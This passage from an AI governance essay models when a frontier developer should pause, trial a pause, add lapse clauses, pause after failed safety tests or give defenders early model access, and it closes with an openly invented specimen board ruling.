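A trial is useful only if its result could persuade A to resume. Suppose, as in the earlier forecast, that a rival brings forward a major release 60% of the time if the pause is backfiring and 20% of the time if it is helping. If the board sees this happen, its probability of backfire rises from 50% to 75%. The expected risk of staying paused is then 0.141. If A resumes, and would lose the whole benefit of a pause that was really helping, the expected risk is

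0.75 × (0.144 − 0.004k) + 0.25 × 0.140 = 0.143 − 0.003k.

A should therefore resume only if it can regain more than two-thirds of the lost ground. Even if it can regain all of it, planning to check reduces overall expected risk only from 0.138 to 0.1376. A trial is worth much more if the signal is clear, but getting a clear signal probably takes longer than two weeks.

Products are easier to trial than pauses. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that first gives a system to a limited group, after which a regulator either permits full release or withdraws it. The chance of learning something from µ users is (µ/κ)^α, where κ is the number that guarantees an answer and α is less than 1. If α is one-half, a trial with 1% of κ has a 10% chance of learning something and a trial with 25% has a 50% chance, so the first few users teach the most.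 The first days of a pause probably teach the least, because rivals need time to notice it, hire people and change their plans. A trial pause has to be long enough for them to react but short enough for A to recover.

A lapse clause addresses the second problem. A might pause for 60 days and extend the pause only if B and C also slow down, much as Irving proposes. The clause gives rivals a reason to follow, since they know A will otherwise resume development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a national version, in which the United States limits the risk each company may take and tightens or relaxes the limit depending on what China does.

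If one system will be decisive, a pause should lapse when rivals ignore it. But if each developer could cause a separate catastrophe, that condition would end a useful pause. A board that cannot tell which case applies could make the pause lapse only if a rival speeds up or is about to take the lead.

### A pause that starts when a model fails its tests

A could also agree in advance to stop when its own safety tests go badly. Alaga and Schuett proposed such a scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same. The developer then isolates the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards. Everyone resumes once the models meet a safety threshold,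 which could be stricter than the one that started the pause.

A could adopt the scheme for itself without waiting for others. Failed tests do not show how rivals would respond, but they do affect whether a pause would backfire. In the running example, A's system has a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is decisive and a rival's has 20%. Suppose that failed tests raise the estimate for A's system to 16%. Total risk if A continues becomes

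0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.176.

Even if rivals do not change, a pause now helps as long as it brings the risk from A's system below 14%, because A's place would go to a rival that is only slightly more dangerous. A pause triggered by failed tests is therefore more likely to help than one scheduled in advance. The advantage shrinks if the failure reveals a danger in everyone's models. If the rivals' risk also rises by six points, to 26%, the pause must bring A's risk below 11%. Alaga and Schuett expect similar models to develop similar dangers, so they want other developers to stop too.

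The tests also have to give a warning early enough. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures the value of a month's pause as

m·A − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A (here not the company) is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger from the present model during the wait. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan's formulas imply that a one-month pause at the start, with research computing moved to safety work, would lower that to about 68%. After about month 17 such a pause would do more harm than good, because the existing model would already be very dangerous and little danger would remain for new knowledge to prevent.

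Three-quarters of the danger in this scenario comes in the last three months, so tests that lag by a few months could miss the best time to stop. If stronger models make better research assistants, there is some reason to wait. When Gan assumes that safety research becomes three times as productive and that half of early safety knowledge goes out of date, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to month nine. Waiting helps only slightly, as the chance of catastrophe falls to 27% instead of 30%. Gan represents the rival only by a limit on delay, so these results concern when to pause, not whether others would take A's place.

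### Slower release with continued research

A could also keep training and withhold only its finished models, which protects its lead better than a pause but leaves the danger inside the company. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who cannot get a similar one elsewhere. In the paper's illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43. Withholding could therefore delay defenders longer than the attackers it is meant to stop. It would still delay less skilled attackers, who have few alternatives.

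One compromise is to give selected defenders the model first. They get an exclusive head start only if they put their protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the public release comes after τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With Commey's λ of 0.95 and defenders who need six months on average, a six-month window succeeds 52% of the time and a one-year window 64%. If defenders needed only three months, the six-month window would succeed 74% of the time, so helping them work twice as fast would do more good than doubling the delay. Defenders' speed matters because, as Anthropic reported in June, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks, making repair a bigger obstacle than finding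 flaws.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) also favours giving defenders a new model first. It compares that policy with immediate public release for five models, including Mythos Preview, and finds it better across the range of costs examined. The inputs are estimates from an "LLM-Delphi" panel, not measured harm.

Guerreiro and colleagues find limited release most useful when uncertainty is high and the developer can withdraw the product. Limited release therefore suits a model on A's own servers much better than one that people can download. They also assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, so they have the regulator decide what happens after the trial. For the same reason, A's board could let an outside body judge when defenders are ready.

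### Whether conditional promises would last

Critics can fairly object that a company will abandon a conditional promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and Anthropic has already dropped its own promise to pause. Alaga and Schuett expect public pressure to weaken if pauses are rare and the media lose interest, and they warn that a developer could risk its reputation for a very profitable model. A contract may not be enough either, because a developer could break it and pay the penalty.

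If breaking a pause would earn A $3 billion and outsiders would detect it 75% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion to make breaking it unprofitable on average. Alaga and Schuett suggest linking penalties to revenue and asking cloud companies to cut off computing power during a pause. For the near term, they prefer a single auditor that tests several developers' models, tells the others when one fails, and decides when they may resume. This also reduces the risk of breaking competition law, since the developers need not make any agreement with one another. The Existential Risk Observatory proposes a treaty under which countries would pause when government AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

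Even with an outside judge, a developer can train a model to pass the tests, a developer that is behind may want to trigger a pause so that it can catch up, and the leader may want a pause to hold its rivals back. Secret tests and protection for whistleblowers would help with these problems.

A's board can also make a promise easier to keep by promising less. A gives up less in a 60-day pause with a published end date than in an open-ended one, and a lapse clause releases A when it would have the best excuse to break its word. Regular short pauses would keep the staff in practice, and outsiders could notice if A skipped one. None of this would bind a board determined to continue, which is the main argument for a law. But if A breaks a promise to extend the pause, it will still have stopped for 60 days. B and C would then not trust A's next offer, which may be a greater loss than the missed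 extension.

### A specimen ruling

The ruling below applies these rules to the running example. All the facts in it are invented.

| | Ruling of A's board, January 15, 2027 |
|---|---|
| Claim | A's managers claim that a pause by A alone from February 1 to July 31, 2027 would backfire. They mean that it would raise the chance of any developer's AI causing a global catastrophe by the end of 2036, compared with A's present plans. |
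| Terms of the pause | A stops training models more capable than its present ones. It keeps its chips, moves researchers to safety work and goes on selling existing models. B and C remain free to continue. |
| Default | A pauses if the managers do not prove their claim. |
| Burden and standard | The managers must show that backfire is more than two-thirds likely, because wrongly continuing would add twice as much risk as wrongly pausing. Pause advocates must produce some evidence that rivals would become more careful. |
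| Evidence admitted | An outside evaluator confirmed that B is three months behind A and has weaker safeguards. We consider this twice as likely if the claim is true. B adopted A's last costly safety measure within two months, before any law required it. We consider this half as likely if the claim is true. |
| Evidence discounted | The finance chief's forecast of backfire changes the odds only by 9 to 7. Three campaign groups rely on one article that we had already read, so their statements add nothing. A's lost revenue has no bearing on total risk. |
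| Finding | Starting from even odds, 2 × ½ × 9/7 makes the odds of backfire 9 to 7, or 56%. The managers have not proved their claim. |
| Decision | A pauses on February 1. Expected total risk is 0.1388, compared with 0.1400 if A continues. |
| Review | We will review the pause on April 1, before A has used up its three-month lead. If we cannot agree, the pause continues until July 31 and then ends. |
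| Findings that would reverse the decision | B or C brings forward a major release by a month or more, and A can still regain over half of the lost ground. An evaluator finds B's safeguards much weaker than we thought. A's safety team reports that the extra time is not making A's own systems safer. |

If the first of the reversing findings has the reliability assumed for the trial pause, it would triple the odds of backfire and raise its probability to 79%. Resuming would then be safer if A could regain more than about 52% of the lost ground. Recovery matters because stopping a harmful pause helps little if the harm is already permanent.

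Boards and their critics could easily misread such a ruling or make mistakes in writing one:

- They may treat failure to prove backfire as proof of help. This board thinks backfire slightly more likely than not, and pauses because wrongly continuing would do more harm.
- They may order another report when no possible answer would change the decision.
- They may think of waiting for evidence as neutral, although A goes on training in the meantime.
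- They may call a pause reversible because A can switch its computers back on, without asking whether it can recover its lead.
- They may let the claim change during the argument, so that evidence about a two-week pause decides the case for a six-month one.
- They may judge the decision by what happens next. A pause that was the better choice at 56% can still backfire, and a year without a catastrophe would be likely whichever course A had taken.
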